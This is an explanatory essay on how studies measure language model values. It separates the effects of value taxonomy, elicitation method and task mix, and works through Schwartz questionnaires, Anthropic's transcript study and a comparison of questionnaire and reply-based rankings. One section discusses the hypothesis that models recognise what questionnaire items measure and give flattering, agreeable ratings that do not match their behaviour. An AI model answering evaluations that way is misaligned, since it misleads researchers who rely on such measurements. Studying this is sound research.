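# Separating the effect of the value taxonomy from elicitation method and task mix in studies of language model values

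## What a study of model values measures, and the three choices behind every result

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are often asked questions that have no single right answer, including whether to change jobs, how to word a difficult letter, and what to make of a historical dispute. Each answer favours some considerations over others, and since the early 2020s psychologists and computer scientists have tried to describe which ones. They usually publish a value profile, a list of scores or frequencies that shows how strongly or how often a model expresses each kind of value.

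Published profiles of model values disagree. In *Assessing the Alignment of Large Language Models With Human Values*, Hadar-Shoval, Asraf and colleagues (2024) gave four chatbots a psychological questionnaire in August 2023 and found that all four prioritized universalism (concern for all people and for nature) and self-direction (independent thought and action). Newer profiles that use the same categories often rank benevolence (care for the people close to one) near the top. One table in *STONIC* (2026) compares four profiles, and benevolence is among the top four of ten values in each. But when Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) labelled the values in real conversations with Claude for *Values in the Wild*, the most common labels were helpfulness, professionalism, transparency, clarity and thoroughness. The two kinds of profile have almost no terms in common, but both may accurately describe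 what the researchers measured.

The disagreement may come from the categories, as people often say, but the studies also differ in how the researchers got their evidence and in what they asked the models to do. Either of these differences could produce such a disagreement even if the categories were the same.

### What counts as a value

Huang and colleagues define a value as a normative consideration that guides how a model settles on a response, where "normative" means concerned with what is good or what someone ought to do. Suppose a user complains that their job does not match the role they signed up for. A coder (the person or model that assigns value labels to a text) could label a reply "personal agency" if it suggests ways to reshape the role, or "professional growth" if it presents the mismatch as a chance to learn new skills, even if the reply doesn't name the value.

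This definition covers only the model's text and does not imply that the model has wishes, convictions or goals. Hadar-Shoval and colleagues hold that language models do not inherently possess values, so they asked each chatbot to rate how well a statement matched the personality that its creators had intended. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) also distinguish the value that a text expresses from the preference of the model that reads it. A model can recognise an appeal to tradition in a paragraph without favouring tradition in its own answers. So "the model values clarity" is shorthand for "coders find clarity in many of its answers", and "the model values universalism" may be shorthand for "it gives high ratings to statements about equality and nature".

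Psychologists usually mean something narrower by "value". The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory most of the questionnaire studies borrow, defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, differ in importance and guide people's lives. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, Schwartz (2023) also rejects the view that modes of conduct count as values alongside goals. Clarity and thoroughness look much like modes of conduct, since they are ways of answering well, so they may not qualify under his definition, although the broader definition easily includes them. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from how "value" is defined, before any list of values is drawn up.

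### The taxonomy

A value taxonomy, or scheme, is the set of defined categories into which researchers sort expressed values. For example, if a model replies kindly to someone arranging care for a sick parent and sets out the options in a sensible order, a coder using Schwartz's list would probably choose "benevolence". A coder who is free to invent labels might give the same reply "helpfulness", "clarity" and "family wellbeing".

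Value categories with different names can overlap. Schwartz lists "helpful" and "honest" among the items that mark benevolence, so one study could count as helpfulness what another counts as benevolence. The match is imperfect because his benevolence concerns people with whom one is in frequent personal contact, and a chatbot's user is more like a customer or a stranger.

A theory-driven taxonomy takes its categories from a theory of human values. Schwartz derives his ten values from three requirements that he regards as universal: the biological needs of individuals, the need to coordinate with other people, and the survival and welfare of groups. Conformity, for example, follows from the last two, because interaction breaks down when people act on every impulse that might hurt others.

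| Value | Central goal | Some items that mark it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently | creativity, freedom, curiosity |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | daring, a varied life |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | enjoying life, self-indulgence |
| Achievement | Success through competence, by society's standards | ambition, capability |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | wealth, authority |
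| Security | Safety and stability of self, relationships and society | family security, social order |
| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that could harm others or break norms | politeness, obedience |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | devoutness, moderation |
| Benevolence | Welfare of the people one deals with often | helpfulness, honesty, loyalty |
| Universalism | Understanding and protection of all people and of nature | equality, social justice, care for the environment |

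The rows roughly follow the order of the values around a circle, so the last row is next to the first. Neighbouring values have compatible motives. For example, a person who pursues personal success (achievement) often strengthens their social position (power) by the same act. Values on opposite sides conflict. Pursuing one's own success can leave less room for the welfare of others, and seeking novelty can weaken old customs. Two axes summarise the arrangement. The first runs from power and achievement (self-enhancement) to universalism and benevolence (self-transcendence). The second runs from self-direction and stimulation (openness to change) to security, conformity and tradition (conservation). Hedonism belongs partly to openness to change and partly to self-enhancement.

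Schwartz reports this basic structure in samples from 67 nations. That is a good deal of evidence about people, but it cannot settle whether a language model's answers fall into the same pattern of compatible and opposed motives.

The theory also does not fix the number of categories. The circle is a continuum, and Schwartz (2021), in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, allows researchers to divide it into as many or as few categories as they find useful. His own publications use four, ten and nineteen. In the nineteen-value version, universalism splits into tolerance, concern for justice and equality, and care for nature, while benevolence splits into caring and dependability. These splits can change any ranking based on counts, because a value that ranks first as one category can rank lower once its count is divided among three.

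A bottom-up taxonomy starts from the answers. The general recipe runs as follows.

1. A coder, nowadays usually a language model, reads each conversation and writes a short label for every value that the assistant's replies express, such as "patient autonomy" or "historical accuracy". A large collection yields thousands of labels, many of them near-duplicates.
2. An embedding model converts each label into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that labels with similar meanings get vectors that lie close together.
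3. A clustering algorithm groups the vectors. The common choice, k-means, begins with *k* provisional centres, assigns every label to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its labels, and repeats these two steps until the assignments stop changing. Each round lowers, or at least does not raise, the sum of the squared distances between the labels and their centres.
4. A person or a model gives each cluster a name and a description. Further grouping of the clusters produces broad categories above the narrow ones.

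Huang and colleagues built their taxonomy this way and edited the names by hand. This kind of taxonomy doesn't draw on Schwartz, but it still depends on its makers' choices. The instruction to the coder determines what counts as a value, and *k* sets how fine the categories are. The names matter too, because a cluster containing "tact", "courtesy" and "warmth" could be called "professionalism" or "kindness", and readers would form rather different ideas of the model.

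### The elicitation method

The elicitation method is how researchers get evidence from the model. They can ask it to rate questionnaire items, choose between options, or write a free answer. To find out how a model weighs honesty against kindness, they could ask it to rate a statement about the importance of telling the truth. They could also ask it to choose between a frank and a gentle reply to a friend's bad poem, or give it the poem and ask for comments. These three methods may give different results.

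Studies in this field repeatedly use Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ), a self-report questionnaire. Each item describes a person in a sentence or two, and respondents rate how much that person is like them on a six-point scale from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". For example, one benevolence item, which *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) reprints in gender-neutral wording, describes a person who thinks it is very important to help the people around them and look after their well-being. The main versions have 21, 40 or 57 items.

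Researchers score the answers by averaging the items that belong to each value. They then commonly subtract the respondent's average over all the items, because some people rate everything highly and others stay near the middle. The resulting score measures the relative priority of each value. This differs from the share of conversations in which a coder finds "helpfulness", even if the categories match.

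Schwartz prefers portraits of people to abstract words in his questionnaire because respondents can recognise their own values by comparing themselves with somebody else, even if they have never put those values into words. He also leaves out any setting, such as work or family, because his theory concerns goals that hold across situations. He concedes that self-reports might be lip service, so he cites studies that link people's answers to their behaviour, from voting to the choice of a medical specialty. Those studies were of people, so researchers who give the questionnaire to a language model need their own evidence that its ratings go with its behaviour.

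When a model is the respondent, it is also not entirely clear whom "like me" refers to. Hadar-Shoval and colleagues asked about the personality that the model's creators wanted. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) includes one prompt that tells the model to answer like an individual reflecting on their current internal state, and another that asks about the values typically associated with the model's responses and behaviour. All three approaches count as "giving the model the PVQ", but the correct ratings could be different for each.

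Researchers can also keep Schwartz's categories without asking models to describe themselves. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compares PVQ ratings with a second measure of the same ten values, based on how likely the model is to generate each of a set of ready-made replies to real queries. Earlier research had used human raters' judgments to link those replies to Schwartz's values.

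### The task mix

The task mix is the proportion of each kind of request (coding, writing, personal advice and so on) in the material. Suppose annotators find clarity in 80% of a model's answers to coding questions and in 20% of its answers to personal ones. A collection with three coding questions for every personal question gives an overall rate of 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 20% = 65%. Reversing the proportions lowers the rate to 35%, even though the model's behavior is the same.

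In studies of naturalistic transcripts, which are records of real conversations not written for a test, the task mix depends on who used the product in that period. A questionnaire also has a task mix, but in the PVQ it consists entirely of rating portraits. The model therefore has no occasion to show the values that other tasks, such as explaining a database error, would call for.

### Confounding, and what it takes to hold something fixed

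A baker switches to a new flour, uses a new oven and bakes the bread ten minutes longer, all on the same day, and the loaf comes out dense. The flour may be to blame, but the baker can't tell, because the oven and the baking time changed too. Statisticians call this confounding, which means that two or more factors change together, so the data cannot show which of them made the difference. The contrast at the start of this section has the same problem. One side uses Schwartz's categories, self-ratings and a single artificial task, while the other uses a bottom-up scheme, free answers and the requests users happened to make that week.

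Holding a factor fixed means keeping it the same on both sides of a comparison while something else changes. To test the effect of the taxonomy, the same coder labels one set of written answers twice, once under each scheme. Any change in the conclusion comes from the taxonomy, and the size of that change is the scheme effect. A test of elicitation keeps the model, taxonomy and subject matter the same and varies only how the researchers ask. A test of task mix keeps the model, taxonomy and elicitation method the same and varies the proportions of the requests.

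Taxonomy, elicitation method and task mix are not easy to separate. Researchers write questionnaire items to fit particular categories, and a coder cannot relabel a rating of 5 under another taxonomy, so the double-labelling test needs free text. A bottom-up taxonomy also depends on the tasks it was built from. One developed from programming sessions would have fine distinctions for technical quality and perhaps a single category for grief.

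The measured effect of one choice can also depend on the conditions in which it is tested. Schwartz describes an example from opinion research, a four-item survey that sorts people into "materialists" and "post-materialists". Clarke and colleagues showed that replacing the item "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs" substantially changed how many people counted as materialists. The jobs item produced more materialists when unemployment was high, and the prices item produced more when inflation was high. A researcher who compared the two versions only in a year of high inflation would have measured the difference correctly for that year but got its direction wrong for a year of mass unemployment.

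## Listing everything that differs between two conflicting studies

When two studies disagree, the first step is to list everything that differs between them, including details that seem unimportant. The best-known case to practise on is the comparison of *Values in the Wild* with the questionnaire studies that use Schwartz's values.

### How Anthropic got its profile

Huang and colleagues work at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. They began with a random sample of 700,000 Claude.ai conversations from free and paid accounts, held between 18 and 25 February 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the model in 91.0% of them, and the rest used other Claude 3 and 3.5 models.

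They then dropped conversations in which values would hardly show. A smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, graded each conversation on a four-level scale from objective (such as a question about the chemical formula for photosynthesis) to subjective (such as whether to leave a tech job in the city for a rural homestead). The researchers kept the two most subjective levels, which left 308,210 conversations (44.0%), so the filter also changed the task mix. Human reviewers checked 90 conversations and agreed with the filter's decision to keep or drop them in 97.8% of cases.

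Next, Claude 3.5 Sonnet read each remaining conversation and named the values in the assistant's replies, without a list to choose from. Huang and colleagues told it to look for places where the assistant endorsed the user's values, brought in new ones or redirected the request, and to label each value in one to four words. It could also answer "none". The labels therefore cover values that a reply implies as well as those it states.

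This produced 3,307 distinct values, at an average of four per conversation. Most are rare: three quarters of them turn up less than 0.04% of the time. Clustering sorted the 3,307 values into 266 groups, those into 26, and those into five. The number five was a setting that the researchers chose, so it is no discovery about Claude. The five top categories have these shares of all value labels:

- practical values, such as efficiency and quality of work: 31.4%
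- epistemic values, which concern knowledge and sound reasoning: 22.2%
- social values, which concern relationships and communities: 21.4%
- protective values, which concern safety and the prevention of harm: 13.9%
- personal values, such as growth and authenticity: 11.1%

The published figures for single values use a different denominator, the number of subjective conversations. Helpfulness appears in 23.4% of them, professionalism in 22.9%, transparency in 17.4%, clarity in 16.6% and thoroughness in 14.3%. Together, these five values account for about 95 of the roughly 400 labels in every hundred conversations, or nearly 24%. The denominators are easy to mix up. In a figure caption of their web summary, Huang and colleagues describe the five top-level shares as percentages of conversations. That is almost certainly wrong, because the shares add up to exactly 100% while an average conversation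 carries four labels.

### What the authors infer from it

Practical and epistemic values together account for 53.6% of the labels. Huang and colleagues note that few human value frameworks have room for values like "logical coherence" or "strategic thinking". They also find that the most common values, which centre on competent service, vary least from task to task. Schwartz uses the word "value" only for what holds across situations. From this they infer that AI systems may need their own value frameworks to reflect their particular roles and capabilities.

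They are right to word this cautiously. They attribute the practical and epistemic majority to people often using Claude for cognitive work. If that is correct, the majority reflects the task mix and gives little reason to replace a theory of values. The stability is also only relative. Even transparency, the steadiest value, is far more frequent in some tasks than in others, with a standard deviation across tasks of 1.23 times the mean.

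A human comparison is also missing. If someone recorded a librarian's week at the enquiry desk and had a coder label the values in the answers, the coder would probably find a lot of helpfulness, clarity and thoroughness, but nobody would conclude that librarians need a separate theory of values. The users in the Claude conversations cannot serve as this comparison, because they were asking for help, not giving it, and Huang and colleagues counted only the values that users stated outright.

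Huang and colleagues also remark that every one of Schwartz's values has an equivalent in their taxonomy. If so, a coder using their bottom-up scheme could have recorded benevolence, tradition and the others. Schwartz's scheme has no category for clarity or logical coherence, so a questionnaire built on it cannot produce a profile dominated by epistemic values, whatever the model is like. The taxonomy must therefore explain at least why clarity and logical coherence never appear in questionnaire profiles, but how much of the remaining disagreement it explains is still open. The equivalents are also rough. Huang and colleagues match Schwartz's "stimulation" with clusters including "intellectual curiosity and exploration", while Schwartz lists curiosity under self-direction.

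*Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025) offers somewhat better-matched evidence. It presents a system of five values for language models and compares it with Schwartz scores for the same models. Several of the new values correlate fairly strongly with a Schwartz value: self-competence with achievement (0.66), social responsibility with benevolence (0.65), and rule-following with security (0.62). Rationality's highest correlation is only 0.47, with universalism, and the paper interprets this as a divergence between language models and human value systems. That may be correct, but Schwartz's list has no category for rationality, so scores for people might show the same weak correlations. Rationality may also be predictable from several Schwartz scores together, even if no single score predicts it well.

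### The questionnaire side of the comparison

*Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* (2024) is a good example of the questionnaire studies. It gave the 57-item version of Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire to six models, including GPT-4, Gemini Pro and two sizes of Llama 3.1. It ran each model 300 times across five prompts, half with the male wording of the portraits and half with the female.

According to *Embedded values-like shape ethical reasoning of large language models*, this version has three items for each of the nineteen values. A value's score is again the average of its items minus the respondent's overall average. If a model rates the three items for one kind of universalism 6, 6 and 5, and its overall average is 4.4, the score is 5.67 − 4.4 = 1.27. Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 on the items for one kind of power give 1.67 − 4.4 = −2.73. Because every score is relative to the same average,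 the nineteen scores add up to zero, and one score can rise only if others fall.

The format still includes wording meant for human respondents. *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports using the 40-item version with Gemini, ChatGPT and DeepSeek, and quotes an instruction to tick the box to the right of each description.

The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) describes a prosocial pattern, in which models score high on universalism, benevolence, conformity and security and low on power and achievement. The details vary between studies. In *Value Portrait* (2025), which covers 44 models and uses its own items, most models score highest on benevolence, security and self-direction.

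### The audit table

| | Huang and colleagues | *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* |
|---|---|---|
| Source of text | Conversations that users started for their own purposes | Ready-made descriptions of fictional people |
| Task content | Whatever users asked that week, without the mostly factual requests | One task: judging one's likeness to a described person |
| Response format | Free writing, in one or more replies | A number from 1 to 6 |
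| Unit counted | Share of conversations, or of all labels, with a given value | Average rating per value, relative to the respondent's overall average (standard scoring) |
| Coder | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | None: a scoring key assigns each item to a value in advance |
| Taxonomy | 3,307 labels from the transcripts, in groups of 266, 26 and 5 | Schwartz's nineteen values |
| Models | Claude 3 and 3.5 families | GPT-4, Gemini Pro, two Llama and two Gemma models |

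The two studies differ in every row of the table. Task content is part of the task mix, and source and response format mostly belong to the elicitation method. The unit and the coder are easy to overlook because they don't fit under taxonomy, elicitation method or task mix, but either could produce a disagreement on its own.

The unit of measurement needs particular care, because two studies that use different units can rank values differently and both be right. A questionnaire score is meant to measure how much a value matters to the respondent, while a label count measures how often the value comes up. A doctor may care far more about her patients' confidentiality than about tidy paperwork, so confidentiality could lead her questionnaire scores, but paperwork could lead a label count from a recording of her week because it comes up much more often.

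The studies also tested different models, as the last row shows, and people seldom mention this cause. Hadar-Shoval and colleagues included Claude among their four chatbots, but they tested it in August 2023, before the Claude 3 family existed.

### Why the gap cannot be divided among its causes

Even if the unit, the coder and the models were the same in both studies, the taxonomy, elicitation method and task mix would still differ. Each of these three has two settings, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible combinations. The published comparison covers two of them: Schwartz's values with ratings of portraits, and bottom-up values with free answers to users' requests.

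Now suppose that researchers agree on a score from 0 to 100 for how far competence outranks care for people in a profile, and that they can compute it under either taxonomy. The questionnaire study gets 10 and the transcript study gets 50. (These numbers are invented.) To split the gap of 40 points, one would walk from one study to the other and change a single factor at each step:

1. Start from Schwartz's values, ratings and portraits, with a score of 10.
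2. Replace the portraits with the topics of users' requests, but keep the ratings and Schwartz's values. Call the unknown score *a*.
3. Replace the ratings with free answers. Call the unknown score *b*.
4. Replace Schwartz's values with the bottom-up ones, which gives 50.

The task mix then accounts for *a* − 10 points, the elicitation method for *b* − *a*, and the taxonomy for 50 − *b*. These sum to 40 whatever *a* and *b* are, because *a* and *b* cancel out. Given only the two published scores, *a* and *b* could therefore each be anywhere on the scale.

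| *a* | *b* | Task mix | Elicitation | Taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| 12 | 48 | 2 | 36 | 2 |
| 45 | 49 | 35 | 4 | 1 |
| 30 | 70 | 20 | 40 | −20 |

All four rows fit the published results equally well. In the last one, the bottom-up taxonomy makes the two profiles more alike, but the other factors more than offset this. The separate effects are not identified, in the statistical sense that even perfect data of this kind would fit many different answers. Another hundred questionnaire studies would give a more precise estimate of the 10, and another million conversations would do the same for the 50, but neither would help estimate *a* or *b*. If the factors interact, making the same changes in a different order can also change each factor's share, so researchers would need more of the eight combinations than the four on this path.

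Matching two studies on a single row does not make them comparable. By 2026 researchers had profiled the same two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, in both ways. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 106 models questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, and converted the answers into scores on Schwartz's ten values. They sorted about 95,000 human respondents into five types and matched each model to a type. Sonnet 4.6 matched a type high in stimulation, power and self-direction, and Opus 4.6 matched one high in power but with almost no stimulation.

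Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, of July 2026, describes Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 differently. The researchers merged the 3,307 values into 339 and had a coder mark each as present or absent in 309,815 subjective conversations. According to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, the conversations date from May 2026 and the coder was Sonnet 4.6. After statistical controls for task, topic and the user's own values, Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards warmth and deference, and Opus 4.6 towards rigour. The models are the same in both studies, but nearly every other row of the audit differs, so it isn't clear that the two descriptions of Sonnet 4.6 conflict, although deference and power look like opposites.

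The result of Zhang and colleagues also fits poorly with the taxonomy explanation. They use Schwartz's ten values, as the questionnaire studies do, but the human type they find closest to the larger commercial models scores high on power, which is near the bottom of the usual questionnaire profile. A model can resemble a group of people overall without sharing its score on every value, so this doesn't prove that the results conflict, but it suggests that profiles can differ even when the categories are the same.

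### What each explanation predicts

Because the published gap fits every explanation, a useful test has to change one factor and leave the others alone.

If the taxonomy explains the conflict, relabeling the February 2025 transcripts with Schwartz's ten values should produce something like the questionnaire profile, with benevolence and universalism near the top and power near the bottom. But a coder might file help with job applications and marketing plans under achievement, which ranks low in the questionnaire results, or might find none of the ten values in many replies. A coder using Schwartz's list will write "benevolence" and never "helpfulness" whatever the transcripts contain, so a change in labels alone is not evidence. The test needs a conclusion that can be stated in both schemes, such as which of two models shows more concern for people's welfare.

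If the elicitation method explains the conflict, a model's ratings and its written advice should rank values differently even when both are analysed with Schwartz's categories and cover the same subjects. To test this, a researcher could ask a model to rate the portrait of someone who cares for the people close to them, then ask it whether to spend every Friday driving a sick neighbour to hospital. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* notes that questionnaire profiles frequently diverge from what models express in open-ended interactions. This fits the prediction, but open-ended interactions usually also bring new subjects, so the task mix may have caused some of the divergence.

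If personal advice replaces coding and business writing in the task mix, practical and epistemic values should lose their majority in written answers labeled by the same coder under the same scheme. The Anthropic data contain hints of this. "Healthy boundaries" and "mutual respect" appear more often in relationship advice than in other tasks, and "historical accuracy" appears more often in discussions of controversial historical events. But these are associations between single labels and single tasks, so we can't tell from them whether the 53.6% would fall to 50% or to 20%.

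More than one prediction may come true. The question would then be how large each effect is.

### The missing combinations can exist

The confounding is avoidable. Schwartz's values are usually studied with questionnaires and bottom-up values with transcripts, but researchers have already studied each with other methods.

*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) applies Schwartz's ten values to free-text advice. The coding model and human annotators agreed reasonably well only after the definitions were adjusted. For instance, the coder may label stimulation only where excitement or challenge is itself the goal, so advice to learn something new does not count. The taxonomy row of an audit should therefore record the definitions as well as the names, since two studies with "Schwartz's ten values" may be using different categories. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human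 Value Profiles* (2026) uses the nineteen-value version, and a model rates from 1 to 6 how strongly each generated response reflects each value. These ratings describe generated text, even though they look like questionnaire answers.

*Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) builds a bottom-up hierarchy of values for everyday dilemmas. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) borrows the taxonomy of Huang and colleagues, but keeps only the values relevant to moral disputes because the original definition of a value was too broad for its purpose. In that study, models debated who was at fault in a dispute, and Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled each response with up to five values.

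Comparing the Schwartz profile from the advice study with the bottom-up profile from the debates doesn't isolate the effect of the taxonomy, because the requests and the instructions to the coder also differ.

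## Measuring the effect of elicitation with the taxonomy held fixed

Schwartz's ten values are well suited to testing the effect of the elicitation method because researchers can score them in both questionnaires and free text. To run the test, researchers apply both methods to the same models, rank the ten values for each model under each method, and compare the rankings.

Two rankings of the same model's values rarely match exactly, even when the method stays the same, so low agreement between methods is hard to interpret without a baseline. As a baseline, Song and colleagues gave eight models both the 40-item and 21-item versions of Schwartz's questionnaire and measured how well the results agreed. They then measured how well each questionnaire's results agreed with the same model's tendency to produce certain replies to ordinary requests. If the questionnaires agree much better with each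 other than with the replies, something about the change of method has probably altered the measured profile.

### Comparing two rankings

The usual measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ. It is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when one reverses the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated. To calculate it, take the difference *d* between the two ranks of each value, square the differences and add them up. With *n* values,

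ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

For ten values, the lower part of the fraction is 990. Here is the calculation for Qwen2.5-72B, whose 40-item questionnaire and replies agreed best among the eight models:

| Value | Rank in the questionnaire | Rank in the replies | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Universalism | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Benevolence | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Hedonism | 4.5 | 10 | 30.25 |
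| Security | 4.5 | 5 | 0.25 |
| Conformity | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Stimulation | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Tradition | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Achievement | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Power | 10 | 9 | 1 |

The squared rank differences add up to 46.5, so ρ = 1 − 279/990 = 0.72. (Hedonism and security tie in the questionnaire, so they share rank 4.5.) Hedonism alone contributes about two thirds of the total. The other nine values keep nearly the same order, which we can't see from ρ alone.

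Unrelated rankings of ten values often look somewhat alike by chance. Their correlations have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√9, or about 0.33. Researchers can therefore conclude little from a correlation of 0.3 in one model and need results from several.

### From questionnaires to everyday replies

Song and colleagues used a small and a large model from each of four families: Gemma 3, GPT-OSS, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3. All eight are open models, because the method requires the probability that a model assigns to a given text, and companies that sell access to closed models often withhold these probabilities.

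The ready-made replies come from the Value Portrait collection, which has 104 real requests from chatbot logs, Reddit and the advice column Dear Abby, with five possible replies to each. The collection links replies to values using data from 681 people, who rated how similar the replies were to their own thinking and filled in the 21-item questionnaire. For example, a reply counts towards universalism if people with higher universalism scores tended to rate it as more similar to their own thinking, with a correlation of at least 0.30.

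The model then receives each request, and the researchers compute how probable each of the five replies would be as its answer. The score of a value *c* is

score(*c*) = (1/*n*) Σ*ₛ* (1/*mₛ*) Σ*ᵣ* log *P*(*r* | *s*)

Here *s* runs over the *n* requests that have at least one reply linked to the value, *r* runs over the *mₛ* linked replies to that request, and *P*(*r* | *s*) is the probability of the reply given the request. The formula averages the log-probabilities of the linked replies within each request, then averages the results over the requests. Averaging within each request first stops a request with four linked replies from counting four times as much as a request with one.

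The log-probability of a reply is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), so long replies get low scores. If a model gives every token a probability of one half, a reply of ten tokens scores −6.9 and a reply of twenty scores −13.9, even though the tokens are equally probable in both. To check how much this matters, Song and colleagues repeated the analysis with the average log-probability per token. The table gives the mean correlation over the eight models.

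| Rankings compared | Whole reply | Per token |
|---|---|---|
| 40-item and 21-item questionnaires | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Replies and 40-item questionnaire | 0.31 | −0.04 |
| Replies and 21-item questionnaire | 0.28 | −0.16 |

In the whole-reply version, the two questionnaires agreed better with each other than with the replies for all eight models. If the method made no difference, each model would be equally likely to show this pattern or its opposite, and the chance of all eight showing this one would be 1 in 256 (*p* = 0.004). The gap is therefore probably real for these models, but its size depends heavily on a scoring decision that has little to do with values.

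At a correlation of 0.74, a value typically moves about two places between the rankings, and at 0.31 it moves about three and a half. If the rankings were unrelated, it would move about four.

The methods' rankings match more closely at the top than further down. Benevolence is among the three highest values in the 40-item questionnaire for all eight models, counting ties, and has the highest reply score for seven of them. Power ranks higher in the replies than in the questionnaire for every model, and hedonism ranks lower. The other values shift in different directions in different models, so no standard correction can convert questionnaire profiles into reply profiles.

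Neither the formula nor its per-token version compares a linked reply with the other four replies to the same request. A value will therefore score well with any model if most of its linked replies are to requests with predictable answers, such as conventional advice to an upset friend. This could explain part of benevolence's lead. Subtracting the average of the five replies to each request would correct for it.

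### How much of the drop could be noise

Noise in either ranking lowers the correlation between them. The benchmark of 0.74 indicates how noisy the questionnaires are, but Song and colleagues have no second set of requests and replies with which to estimate the noise in the reply scores. If those scores are very noisy, they would correlate poorly with everything, including a perfect measure of the model's values.

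There is some reason to suspect this. The score for self-direction comes from only nine requests, compared with 45 for power, and replies linked to the same value got scores no more alike than replies grouped at random. In the 40-item questionnaire, by contrast, the value an item belongs to explains 53% of the variation in ratings, compared with 23% expected by chance.

Song and colleagues interpret this differently. They think a stable disposition should show up across requests, so its absence suggests that the questionnaires themselves produce the consistency seen in their results. They also replaced the model's probabilities with people's similarity ratings of the same replies, and found that replies linked to the same value got more similar scores than expected by chance, so the replies aren't a random assortment. This supports their case, but a reply's length probably has little effect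 on people's ratings, while it strongly affects a sum of log-probabilities.

The researchers also checked whether questionnaire answers and ratings of replies agree in people. They split 559 of the participants into five groups and tested each group using links between replies and values learned from the other four. People gave higher similarity ratings to replies whose linked values matched their own questionnaire answers (*p* = 0.001). The agreement is reliable but tiny, with a partial correlation of 0.060, which corresponds to less than half of one per cent of the variation in the ratings.

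Most participants rated replies to only eight requests, too few to rank ten values for each person, so there is no human figure to compare with the 0.31. Participants also rated replies written by someone else instead of giving advice themselves, so the check measures recognition more than behaviour. It justifies expecting some agreement in models, but we can't use it to judge whether 0.31 is low.

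### Recognisable wording

Questionnaire items often make it obvious what they measure. Anyone who has read a little psychology can tell that an item about the importance of helping others measures benevolence, and language models have been trained on a lot of psychology. Song and colleagues tested whether models recognize what an item measures by showing seven of them an item with the definition of a value or personality trait and asking whether the item measured it. They scored the answers with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed matches and false ones. The mean F1 was 0.69 for the 40-item questionnaire, 0.72 for the 21-item one, and 0.09 for the Value Portrait replies.

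A model that recognises an item as a test of benevolence can rate all such items highly because high ratings look good. The resulting profile would be consistent and prosocial, but it would have no effect on what the model tells a user who is quarrelling with a sister.

To test the idea directly, the researchers rewrote the 40 items to make the value less obvious and kept the rating scale. The ratings became somewhat less consistent, as the share of variation explained by the value fell from 53% to 43%. The fall appeared in five of the eight models and could be chance (*p* = 0.078). However, the rewriting only partly hid the values, and the models' recognition score fell only from 0.70 to 0.63. Similar rewriting of a personality questionnaire made its items harder to recognise and had a much clearer effect, so hiding the values more thoroughly might also have had a larger effect.

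Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, seems to affect the result. Across four pairs of models, one from before tuning and one from after, the explained share rose from 42% to 61% on the original items but stayed at 45% on the disguised items. Four pairs is a small sample, but all four showed the same pattern, as one would expect if instruction tuning teaches models to give agreeable answers to questions they recognise.

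Another possible explanation for the recognition result is that the models fail to recognise the value in a Value Portrait reply because the text doesn't express it. Value Portrait assigns a reply to a value based on who identified with it, whatever it says, so a reply about keeping receipts could count as tradition if traditional people happened to like it. *STONIC* tried five automatic scorers on these replies and found almost no correlation between the values they detected in the text and the values that human ratings had linked to it. This also raises a doubt about the whole comparison, because Song and colleagues keep Schwartz's ten names on both sides but use different rules for deciding what falls under each name, so the taxonomy is only partly fixed.

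### The items change too

Even if the categories matched perfectly, the two sides of this comparison would differ in more than the response format.

| | Questionnaire | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| What the model reads | A short portrait of a person | A user's message or an account of a dilemma |
| What the prompt requests | A judgment of how much this person is like the model | A natural response, as if the model were addressed or involved |
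| What the researchers record | One of six ratings | The probability of five fixed replies |

Suppose a model rates a portrait of an adventurous person as unlike itself, then gives a high probability to a reply that encourages a user to travel alone. The difference could come from the change in task, from rating to replying, or from the change in content, since the portrait describes a stranger in general terms while the reply concerns a particular person with savings and a free summer. The fall from 0.74 to 0.31 combines the effects of task and content.

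### Keeping the situations the same

*STONIC* addresses part of this problem by testing the model on the same situations in several response formats, with three tasks per situation. It uses 5,144 situations from four existing collections: 104 from Value Portrait, 3,000 dilemmas about AI systems, 1,360 everyday dilemmas and 680 short moral choices. Each situation comes with two prewritten replies, except those from Value Portrait, which come with five.

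- It rates each reply alone, on six steps, by how similar it is to its own thoughts.
- It chooses between two replies. Each pair appears twice, with the order reversed, because models often favour the first or second place.
- It writes a short answer of its own without seeing the replies.

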